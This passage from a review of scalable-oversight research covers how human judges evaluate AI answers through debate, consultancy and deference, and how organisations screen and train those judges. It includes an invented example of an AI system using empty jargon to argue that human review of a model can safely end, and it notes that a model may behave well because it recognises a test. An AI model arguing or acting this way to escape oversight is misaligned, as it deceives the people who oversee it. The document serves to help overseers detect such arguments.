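It also made people's probability estimates less accurate. Their average squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.376 with both arguments and 0.329 with none, where lower is better. People who saw no arguments trusted the model more, which helped because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same trust could have given them the worse score.

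Recchia and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Kenton's experiments with AI judges. When one debater argued for the answer it preferred, debate improved verdicts on the questions that debater got wrong and worsened them on the ones it got right. Overall, debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy.

The study also tested a financial incentive. Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect. But the bonus was small compared with the basic payment of about £18, and it depended on how well an AI could copy them, so the result is weak evidence about paying people directly for correct verdicts.

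People who scored higher on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate (a correlation of .25). Scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were not significantly linked to accuracy, though that test does predict who is impressed by mystical nonsense.

### Research after seeing the answer

It is hard for anyone to judge an unreliable chatbot in seven minutes. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had already done a smaller version of the task satisfactorily, and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read a written answer from GPT-4, updated their probability and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

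People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. A wrong legal answer may still cite a real statute and define its terms correctly. A judge who looks these up can confirm both and may never check the faulty step in the argument. In principle, a search should make judges more confident only if they find something that would be less likely if the answer were false.

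Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 gets wrong also tend to have misleading search results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who saw the wrong answer with a large group who researched the same questions without seeing it. The study had only ten people who worked without AI.

Those ten were right 73% of the time on average, so GPT-4's answers brought no visible gain in accuracy. But individual scores varied much more without the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored close to that. Seeing the AI's answer may therefore raise weak researchers' scores and lower strong ones', although ten people are too few to be sure.

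The list of points to check may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the list did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). The list may have distracted people from better ideas of their own.

The other 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer. Among people without the list, accuracy was 74% with or without this bonus, and those with the bonus still became more confident in wrong answers after their research. The $15 bonus is a more realistic incentive than the £6 one, but Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions at the same time and didn't assign people to the two payment schemes at random.

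The same problem can arise when the judge hasn't seen the model's answer, because the judge may guess it. Suppose the question is whether an AI system is safe to use. The judge can assume that the system will say yes, and may believe it because it is so competent at other tasks. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. Even if a debate presents both sides equally, the judge may already have sided with the AI.

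### How a person and an AI can beat either alone

Earlier results had been more hopeful. In the 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, people who talked with an AI model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. It looked as if ordinary people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the data was less encouraging. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions about factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. We might expect longer conversations to have done better if cross-examination had produced the gains.

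The reanalysis suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, including 20% of those the model gets wrong. The person answers that 20% and copies the model on the other 80%, so together they are right on 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80% of questions. The pair beats the model even though the person never evaluates an argument. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

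This explanation is uncertain. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the extra messages may have done no harm. People had also beaten the model on QuALITY, the reading questions about short stories, but Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the number of messages and accuracy.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which Recchia and colleagues cite, supports the general point. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they tended to beat either alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models have improved, the AI has more often been the better of the two.

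Experiments on oversight should therefore compare each format with deference, which means accepting the model's answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with an oversight format than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' later experiment is not such a test, because it assigned the consultant's answers. Recchia also co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which studies debate.

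### Choosing between deference, both sides and debate

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability a. Judges using a particular format reject a share s of its right answers and correct a share r of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy is then

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

which is higher than the model's own accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than a × s. The more accurate the model is, the more costly it becomes to reject right answers. The table shows what this means for careful judges who wrongly reject only 5% of them.

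| Model's accuracy | Share of its errors that judges must correct to beat deference |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 5% |
| 75% | more than 15% |
| 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 95% |
| 96% | impossible |

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, r was 37.5% and s was about 18%. Judges with those rates would improve the answers of a model that is right less than about 68% of the time, but worsen those of a more accurate model.

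Accuracy is the right measure only if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If it does k times as much harm, judges are worth having when k(1 − a)r > a × s, where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its wrong answers that judges correct, and s is the share of its right answers that they reject. For a model that is right 95% of the time, with k equal to 10, judges need to correct wrong answers at only about twice the rate at which they reject right ones. Reviewers of a safety-critical system can meet that standard even if they lower overall accuracy.

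Deferring to the model makes sense when it has a measured record on similar questions, no available format works better, and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse. Deference is useless for training because it would reward the model for whatever it said. It also can't establish whether a model is trustworthy, since a good record in law or medicine doesn't show that the model is honest about itself.

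When the judge knows or can guess the model's answer, asking for the best argument on each side is a sensible minimum. It takes little effort, and it helped people in Recchia and colleagues' study when the model was wrong. It suits cases where a missed error matters more than a wrongly rejected answer. The judge should record a probability before seeing any arguments, and the organisers should, if possible, hide which answer the model prefers. That way the judge's first opinion is at least their own, and good judges are less likely to drift towards the model's answer.

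A full debate needs stronger justification because it takes more of the judge's time. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which draws on code and logic tasks, recommends first checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it isn't, the judge has little to gain from its criticism. We should also check whether judges verify the criticism or simply take the critic's word for it. Debate is most promising when the critic passes the first check, the judge can verify the points in dispute, and judges disagree about the subject before they start.

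Most of the benefit in that work came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the verdicts. It is therefore reasonable to start with one argument for each side and add rebuttals only if they improve the judges' results.

These choices depend on a, r and s, which an organisation can estimate in a pilot on questions with known answers. A model that is right 95% of the time will make only about ten mistakes in 200 questions, too few to measure how often judges correct them, so the pilot should include extra questions that the model gets wrong. The organisers can then use the pilot's r and s in the formula with the model's real accuracy. Judges who see so many errors may become warier than in ordinary work, so the pilot will probably overstate how often they correct errors.

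## Screening candidate judges

An organisation that pilots a format will usually find that some judges score higher than others. It can also screen candidates before hiring them, using either a proxy test or a work-sample test. A proxy test measures a trait that should go with good judgement, such as low bullshit receptivity or a high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A work-sample test has candidates do a small part of the job, using cases with known answers.

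Proxy tests already exist and take a few minutes, while a work sample can take weeks to build and hours to complete. The choice between them depends on how well the trait a proxy test measures predicts accuracy at judging, and on how much luck affects scores on a short work sample.

### How oversight studies picked their judges

Few published experiments chose judges for their skill. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They required fluent English and a 100% approval rate, meaning that researchers had accepted all of a person's earlier submissions. A perfect approval rate mostly shows that someone finishes tasks and pays attention, but doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues still excluded 29 of the 400 for reading implausibly fast and two more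 for not knowing what had happened in the story they had just read about.

Recchia and colleagues asked for a 97% approval rate in their first study, in which people questioned a chatbot. The freelancers in their second study had all first completed a work sample, a miniature version of the task. But the researchers used it to check that the freelancers were punctual, committed and cooperative, and did not report selecting freelancers for correct answers.

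Rahman et al. and Carro et al. instead selected people for their beliefs, though Rahman et al. also filtered the completed tasks for quality. Selecting for beliefs makes sense in an experiment about formats, but it doesn't show how much better a carefully chosen panel would do.

Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly for agreeing with each other. But if most candidates prefer the longer argument, a candidate who ignores length will often disagree with them and may be rejected, so the error will be even more common on the panel than among the candidates. Parrish and colleagues came closest to selecting for skill in their second experiment, where they kept the 16 people who did best in a pilot.

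Less is known about hiring at AI companies. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, describes the tests that Meta gave to the data labellers who wrote example answers for its Llama 2 model. The labellers had to show that they could read and write well and understood the company's guidelines, and they graded pairs of prompts and responses. Meta did not say whether the people who supplied preference ratings took the same tests.

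### Whether traits predict accuracy

No published study seems to have measured people's bullshit receptivity and then checked how accurately they judge AI arguments or debates. The idea that people who see through meaningless sentences make better oversight judges is therefore a hypothesis. It is plausible because those people also tend to reason better, but most bad arguments from AI systems are false or incomplete rather than meaningless.

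The most direct evidence on any trait comes from the first study by Recchia and colleagues, which found a weak link between numeracy and accuracy. Syllogistic reasoning, the ability to work out what follows from a set of premises, had an even weaker link with accuracy (.15), and neither the Cognitive Reflection Test nor a fourth test had a significant one. Numeracy and syllogistic reasoning also stopped being significant predictors in the study's fuller statistical models. But each person answered only four questions, so their scores depended heavily on luck, and numeracy may matter more than these results suggest.

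Professional background was no better a predictor in the second study. Recchia and colleagues found that experience of law, medicine or constructed languages had no significant effect on how much probability people gave to the right answers, even though the questions covered those subjects.

There is stronger evidence on a neighbouring question, which is who accepts wrong answers from an AI. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved Cognitive Reflection problems, most of them with an optional AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time and corrected it only 20% of the time. (In the remaining cases they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one.)

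People with one standard deviation more trust in AI had about 4.4 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds were 0.37 times as high for people with one standard deviation more fluid intelligence, and 0.46 times as high for those who enjoyed thinking one standard deviation more.

These effects are large, but they don't apply directly to oversight. Someone who can solve the puzzle alone doesn't need to judge the assistant's explanation, whereas an oversight judge often can't solve the problem. Trust in AI also looks partly like a response bias. Trust widened the gap between people's accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong, so hiring only distrustful people could produce judges who also reject good answers. Applicants can also claim to distrust AI just to get the job.

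Candidates' descriptions of their own experience seem to be a particularly weak guide. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people read a debate between AI models about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. Experience of judging or taking part in debates did not predict accuracy. Participants who said they were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they weren't. That difference was only just significant and was one of several comparisons, so familiarity probably doesn't make people worse. People who gave their confidence as 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

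Each participant in that study judged only one debate, so any link between a trait and judging skill looks weaker than it is. The results are still a good reason not to base hiring on a confident interview or a debating trophy.

### How much a test can gain

A standard formula from personnel selection estimates how much more accurate the chosen judges will be than a random group of candidates:

gain = validity × mean z × standard deviation

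Validity is the correlation between test scores and true accuracy on the job. Mean z is how far above average the chosen people scored on the test, in standard deviations. The last term is the standard deviation of true accuracy among the candidates.

In an illustrative example with assumed numbers, candidates' true accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the organisation hires the fifth who score best on a proxy test. If test scores are normally distributed, those hired score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. If the test correlates .3 with true accuracy, they should be more accurate than the average candidate by 0.3 × 1.40 × 8, or about 3.4 percentage points.

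For a work sample, we can calculate the validity from the number of items. Someone who is right 60% of the time won't get exactly 12 out of 20, and the variance that luck adds to the score is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012. The variance of true accuracy is 0.08² = 0.0064. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences:

0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.012) ≈ .35

If the test cases are like those on the job, validity is the square root of reliability, or about .59.

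| Test | Validity | Gain in points | Accuracy of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Proxy | .30 | 3.4 | 63.4% |
| Work sample, 20 items | .59 | 6.6 | 66.6% |
| Work sample, 80 items | .83 | 9.2 | 69.2% |
| Perfect test | 1 | 11.2 | 71.2% |

On these assumptions, a four-item work sample would be as good as the proxy. Even if the proxy's correlation with accuracy were .5, which is more than the evidence supports, a 13-item sample would match it. Adding the proxy to the 20-item test would raise the gain only from 6.6 to about 7.0 points.

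The people hired will do worse on the job than they did on the test, because selecting the top scorers favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. The best fifth would average about 79% on the 20 items, but their true accuracy would be about 67%. An organisation that relied on the test scores would trust its new judges far too much.

The benefit of any screening test depends on how much judges really differ in accuracy. The model that Michael and colleagues fitted implies a standard deviation of five or six points for debates between humans, but more than 20 when one person questions an AI consultant. Khan and colleagues also found that judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy, where the variation came mostly from cases in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. Screening therefore probably matters most where an organisation can't run debates.

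Sometimes candidates barely differ in skill. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, where everyone saw the AI's answer, individual scores on the 48 questions had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, about what luck alone would produce. If the true standard deviation were 4 points, screening with the 20-item work sample would gain 1.9 points and screening with the proxy 1.7, so the work sample would hardly be worth the extra effort. Before building a long test, an organisation should check that scores in its pilot vary by more than luck would explain.

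### What research on hiring adds

Personnel psychologists have compared the same two kinds of test for ordinary jobs and found a smaller advantage for work samples. In an influential 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of work samples at .54 and of general mental ability tests at .51. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such reviews had adjusted their figures upward too much, and lowered the estimates to .33 and .31.

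That research mostly measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, which depend on many things besides skill at one task. An oversight judge mainly gives verdicts that are right or wrong, and a test can consist of exactly such verdicts, so there is good reason to expect a validity higher than .33. But the .59 in the example is a best case, because it assumes that skill on the test is the same as skill on the job.

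If skill at the test cases correlates only .7 with skill at the real ones, validity falls to about .41 and the gain from using 20 items falls to 4.6 points. With a correlation of .5, the work sample's gain is about 3.3 points, no more than the proxy's. The risk is serious in oversight because the test can't include questions that nobody can yet answer. A work sample built from convenient old exam questions could easily lose its whole advantage over the proxy.

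A longer test also costs more. Khan's judges took a little over nine minutes per verdict, so a test of 20 similar items takes about three hours and a test of 80 takes about twelve. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, testing five candidates for each job costs about $270 with the 20-item test and $1,080 with the 80-item test.

Another plan is to give everyone 20 items, then give only the better-scoring half another 60. For 100 candidates, this takes 5,000 verdicts, compared with 8,000 if everyone judges all 80 items. Under the example's assumptions, it would eliminate only about one in ten of the candidates who would have finished in the top fifth after all 80, and their replacements would be nearly as good.

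### Building the work sample

Screening cases should have the same subject and format as the job. Among the crowdworkers in Parrish's study, skill carried over only weakly from one format to another, so someone good at choosing between two debaters may not be as good at questioning a single adviser.

The organiser can test whether candidates notice an empty argument by writing an empty version of a sound one. For judges who will review claims about AI models, the sound argument might be that a model scores 20 points lower on questions written after its training ended than on equally difficult older ones, so it has probably memorised some of the older ones. The empty version could attribute the model's results on the older questions to "the retention dynamics of its parameter space" and draw the same conclusion. That phrase only restates in technical language that the model has memorised something.

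Each sound argument and its empty twin should have the same length, tone and amount of technical vocabulary, or candidates can pass by noticing which kind is longer. Each candidate should see only one of the two. Adding an irrelevant equation to half of the sound arguments and half of the empty ones also helps, because candidates then gain nothing by rejecting every argument that contains an equation. Several specialists should agree on which arguments are sound before anyone takes the test.

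Some empty arguments should defend true conclusions, because otherwise people who happen to know the answers will look like good judges of arguments. Candidates then have to be instructed to judge whether the argument supports its conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. If the job also involves catching fluent falsehoods, the test needs a separate set of those, and candidates should have the sources and tools they would have at work. If the job involves a single AI adviser, the adviser should defend a wrong answer in many of the cases, because Khan's judges differed most in those cases.

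A test made up mostly of empty arguments would favour people who reject everything. With 16 empty arguments and four sound ones, someone who rejects them all scores 80%. With ten of each, that person scores 50%, as does someone who accepts them all.

The organiser can score discrimination with d′ or, more simply, with the share of sound arguments accepted minus the share of empty ones accepted. Both measures give zero to someone who rejects every argument. On a short test, d′ becomes infinite if someone accepts every sound argument or rejects every empty one. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of arguments before calculating each share. If judges will choose between two debaters, leniency doesn't matter and the share of correct choices is enough.

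Speaking order and case difficulty can affect candidates' scores more than differences in skill. In the study by Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. Accuracy also ranged from 29% for one story to 72% for another. All candidates should therefore judge the same cases, or sets that a pilot has shown to be equally hard, and the honest side should speak first in half of them.

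### Leaked answers and unready scales

Many people have already seen the Cognitive Reflection Test. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, give this as a reason for developing new questions. A candidate who remembers that the answer to the bat-and-ball question is 5 cents gets the point without reflecting. The published receptivity scales are just as easy to find, and a candidate only has to know to give low ratings to score well on them.

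Work samples can leak too. If someone whose true accuracy is 60% has seen the answers to five of the 20 items, their expected score rises to 70%. That 10-point gain is larger than the gain from one standard deviation of real skill in the example. Drawing a different selection of cases from a large pool for each round of hiring limits the damage. Coaching is harmless when it teaches people to find the missing step in an argument, and the matched twins make most other kinds of coaching useless.

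Candidates may also get the answers from a chatbot or another person. Recchia and colleagues had their freelancers record their screens while they researched, but allowed substitutes, and at least one participant handed the task to somebody else. If an organisation allows substitutes after a screening test, it no longer knows how good its judges are. A supervised test is safer, though people may still try harder in it than they will months into the job. Planted items can later show whether the test picked the right people.

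The corporate jargon scale predicts workplace decisions and takes little time, but its author, Shane Littrell, cautions that it isn't ready for employee screening or hiring decisions. According to Kara-Yakoubian, he also says researchers still need to test it in other languages and cultures. Littrell thinks no receptivity scale should be used as a "one size fits all" measure, and he doesn't intend this one to replace traditional cognitive tests, according to The Washington Times (2026).

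### Screening judges who also supply values

Screening judges for skill also changes the panel in other ways. Because religious people are slightly more receptive to mystical nonsense, an organisation that hired the fifth of candidates least impressed by it would get judges about 0.4 standard deviations less religious than the average candidate (0.27 × 1.40). That may not matter for checking code, but it does when the same judges decide which answers are offensive or how to balance people's competing interests.

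Whether a panel has to be representative depends on why the developer is consulting people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for the people who rate AI output. They may extend the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Developers should choose people for competence when they want evidence about whether a claim is true. People who exercise authority get it partly from being a random or representative sample, so screening them for ability undermines the reason for consulting them.

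Coyne adds that testing people against the designers' own "gold-standard" answers fits only the first role. A work sample about values would in practice use those answers, because no other answer key exists, and so would select people who agree with the company.

Some screening may still seem necessary, because people often give careless or arbitrary ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many ratings express no real preference, and that developers should check ratings for consistency before combining them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

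If the removed ratings were mostly noise, the new verdicts are closer to what people think. But inconsistency was not random, and if some groups are more likely to fail the check, the remaining raters represent the public less well. A developer can reduce this problem by replacing each removed rater with someone from the same group, or by removing only the unreliable ratings and keeping the rater.

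Proxy tests may also be unfair. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose general aptitude tests excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. The company had not shown that the tests were related to job performance. A work sample is easier to defend as job-related, as long as it doesn't demand more than the work does, such as faster reading or more polished English.

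Coyne's main recommendation is to split a rating task into parts and choose the judges for each part differently. Suppose an AI system argues that a city should close its centre to cars. Judges who have passed a work-sample test can decide whether the data support its estimate of the fall in pollution. A representative panel should decide whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys. Its members need to understand the choice but don't need to be unusually good at spotting bad arguments.

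## Training judges and giving them tools

A course, a warning or a checklist may help judges tell sound arguments from empty ones, or it may only make them stricter with both. Several well-known trials did not separate these two effects.

### Explaining a statement before rating it

Littrell, Fugelsang and Ethan Meyers tested the reflection exercise that made people less receptive to mystical nonsense, but not to scientific nonsense or fake news. According to Kara-Yakoubian, 136 people in the first study rated five mystical nonsense sentences and five motivational quotations, wrote down why they found each one profound or not, and then rated them all again. Further experiments, with 112 to 138 people each, repeated the procedure with scientific statements and news headlines.

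Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to an authority, such as a famous scientist. Even after reflection, scientific nonsense from a supposed expert was sometimes nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source. Littrell suspects that reflection helps only if readers know something about the subject or the text already looks suspicious. Non-experts who judge well-written technical arguments will often lack that knowledge and see nothing suspicious in the text.

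Cruz and Lombrozo had more success with technical text, perhaps because laypeople can notice the gap in a circular explanation. In one experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations with and without jargon, tried to explain the phenomena themselves, and rated the originals again. Jargon added about 1.1 points to satisfaction before the exercise and about 0.5 afterwards. Among those who had read jargon but couldn't reproduce it, self-ratings reflected the quality of their explanations only after they had tried to write one.

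In another experiment, participants had to answer a follow-up question that they could answer only from a complete explanation. This roughly halved the appeal of jargon in circular explanations. But the published estimates imply that ratings fell by about 0.2 points for both circular and complete explanations containing jargon, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.7. The question made participants less impressed by jargon, but not much better at telling complete explanations from circular ones.

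Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining a phenomenon unrelated to the subject at hand also shows people that they understand less than they thought. In experiments by Johnson and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, just reflecting on whether they could explain something made people less overconfident about objects and political policies. A short exercise of this kind might be a good start to a judging session, but lower confidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

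A cruder way to make people think is to slow them down. Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, printed nonsense in either an ordinary font or an ornate script. The script lowered ratings in the first three studies. The fourth study showed 185 students a mix of nonsense and real inspirational quotations. There, the font had no significant effect on ratings and did not widen the gap between quotations and nonsense. Students who spent longer reading nonsense in the ornate script rated it lower, but they chose their own reading times, so this doesn't show that slower reading caused the lower ratings.

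### Critical-thinking courses

General teaching in critical thinking has been studied for longer. In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results from experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations on standardised tests of critical thinking. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen student who had the teaching would outscore one who hadn't about 58% of the time. But the tests measure general reasoning, and a judge needs to apply that reasoning to unfamiliar technical prose.

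Some evidence suggests that training can transfer to errors it did not cover. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* describes a lesson that induced two well-known biases in psychology undergraduates and then explained how the biases work. One was the effect Forer had demonstrated with vague personality sketches, and the students rated their sketch's accuracy at over 80 out of 100. After the lesson, students were less prone to see causes where there were none, although it had not taught them how to identify causal relations.

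Nobody has yet shown that such courses make people less receptive to empty statements. Dolan reports that the researchers who reviewed 46 experiments on receptivity list whether they do as a question for future work.

### Warning people about misleading techniques

Prebunking means preparing people for misleading material before they meet it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* divides its most common form, psychological inoculation, into a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. Issue-based inoculation refutes a particular claim, while technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise tricks used across many claims, such as emotional manipulation. Some programmes supply the counterarguments and others ask participants to write their own. Technique-based inoculation is the natural model for training oversight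 judges, who could be warned, for example, that an unexplained term may be hiding a missing step.

The main criticism is that prebunking makes people doubt everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players how misinformation works. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Instead, players became more likely to call any item false.

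The original studies mostly compared average ratings, and Higham and colleagues explain how such comparisons can mislead. The same problem arises with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1 accepts 95% of true items and 74% of false ones. After a warning, the reader becomes stricter and accepts 69% of true items and 31% of false ones. The gap has grown from 21 to 38 points, but d′ is still 1, so the reader is no better at telling true items from false ones. Because training often changes how strict people are, the difference in acceptance rates is a poor way to evaluate it.

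Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis that did measure discrimination. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and did not make them more suspicious overall.

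In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds this persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false items in these experiments shared obvious but unrealistic giveaways, people could learn to spot those without becoming better at judging real news. He also cites an independent experiment from 2024 which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

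*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* supports the critics. It pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, covering media literacy training as well as inoculation, and found that people became stricter in their judgements but no better at telling true information from false. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* supports the other side. It combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20. General suspicion would have lowered both, although the two averages may not come from the same studies.

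Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, say it isn't yet clear whether such programmes help people tell true news from false or just make them more sceptical. Their review of 67 papers gives a reason to worry about added scepticism, because in 203 of 303 comparisons people already made slightly more mistakes about true news than about false news.

There is little evidence on how long the effects of training last or whether they transfer. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a climate study in which inoculation still gave full protection after a week. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that focused on accuracy made people about 0.11 standard deviations better at recognising false statements for delaying climate action. It did not help them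 with true statements for delay, or with true or false statements for action.

This research all covers news and public controversies, so it is a weak guide to technical arguments. An organisation that wants to warn its judges should test them on matched sound and empty arguments before and after the warning, and compare them with judges who were not warned. If judges accept nearly everything a lone adviser tells them, becoming stricter may be useful in itself, but a simple instruction might achieve that without a course.

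### Practice, feedback and calibration

How well practice with feedback trains a judge depends on the skill. In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, feedback had no significant effect on either discrimination or strictness. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without making them stricter, but the bonuses that Recchia and colleagues offered for judging AI answers had no clear effect.

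Feedback works better for calibration. In a study published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so judges should practise on the kind of material they will judge.

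Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues (2016) studied training outside the laboratory, in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and some received training that took less than an hour and covered methods such as starting from how often similar events happen. Over four years of tournaments, the trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure average squared error, were consistently 6% to 11% better than the control group's. With an improvement of that size, a score of 0.20 would fall to about 0.18 or 0.19.

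That is a good result for an hour of training, and the benefit extended to questions the training had not covered. But forecasters can look up past frequencies and eventually learn what happened, while a judge of AI arguments may be unable to do either. Calibration is also a different skill from discrimination. Someone who gives every argument a 70% chance of being sound, when 70% are sound, is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't help separate sound arguments from unsound ones. Calibration training is most useful when an organisation acts on judges' confidence, for example by sending uncertain cases to a specialist.

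### Three habits and an example

Judges can also question an argument without taking a course. They can restate it in plain words, ask what would make it false, and demand a step they can check. Suppose an AI system argues that its developer can safely stop reviewing a model's actions (the argument and its terms are invented):

> During fine-tuning, the model's policy underwent spectral consolidation, which anchors its goal representations. Its conduct will therefore remain aligned when human review ends.

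In plain words, this becomes "Something happened in training that keeps the model's goals fixed, so it will go on behaving well when nobody is checking." The judge had to write "something" because the argument leaves out what consolidation is and how it fixes goals. The plain version also makes it clear that the argument doesn't show the goals are good, and fixed goals are reassuring only if they are.

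The judge then asks what would show that spectral consolidation had not taken place. If the term describes a real change, some measurement should be able to detect its absence. But if the system answers that an unconsolidated model would misbehave once review ended, then "consolidation" means only that the model will behave well, and the argument is circular.

Finally, the judge asks for a step to check. The system might point to 300 test tasks in which the model broke no rules, even though nothing suggested that anyone would review its work. The judge can confirm this in the logs. This is real evidence that doesn't depend on the technical vocabulary, but it is limited. A model that breaks the rules in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, and the model may have recognised that it was in a test.

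A sound technical argument should also make sense when restated in plain words. For example, "Training loss fell while validation loss rose, so the model is overfitting" means that the model kept improving on its practice examples while getting worse on new ones, so it is learning the practice examples too closely. The judge can check this claim by looking at the two loss curves, and it would count against the claim if both fell. A judge who doesn't know the terms will need help to restate the argument, so judges who can't restate an argument should ask about it before rejecting it.

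Restating has the most direct support, because it resembles the explaining exercises. Those exercises had mixed results with technical text, and researchers measured their effect on ratings, not on the accuracy of verdicts. Littrell says researchers still need to test whether thinking of counterarguments helps people judge nonsense. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar habit in 1984. They found that asking people to consider the opposite possibility made them less biased in assessing evidence, and worked better than telling them to be fair.

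The evidence for demanding a checkable step is indirect and comes mainly from debates with verified quotations. The choice of step matters, since Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident even in wrong answers. In the example, it would be easy to confirm that the model had been fine-tuned, but this would not show that the argument was right.

### When an AI critic helps

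An AI critic can do some of this questioning by pointing out possible flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested when this helps. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only from the solver. The judge could always see the whole problem.

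The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The critic therefore helped judges tell right solutions from wrong ones and did not just make them stricter.

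In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but it helped only if it also classified solutions better than the unaided judge and the judge verified its criticism.

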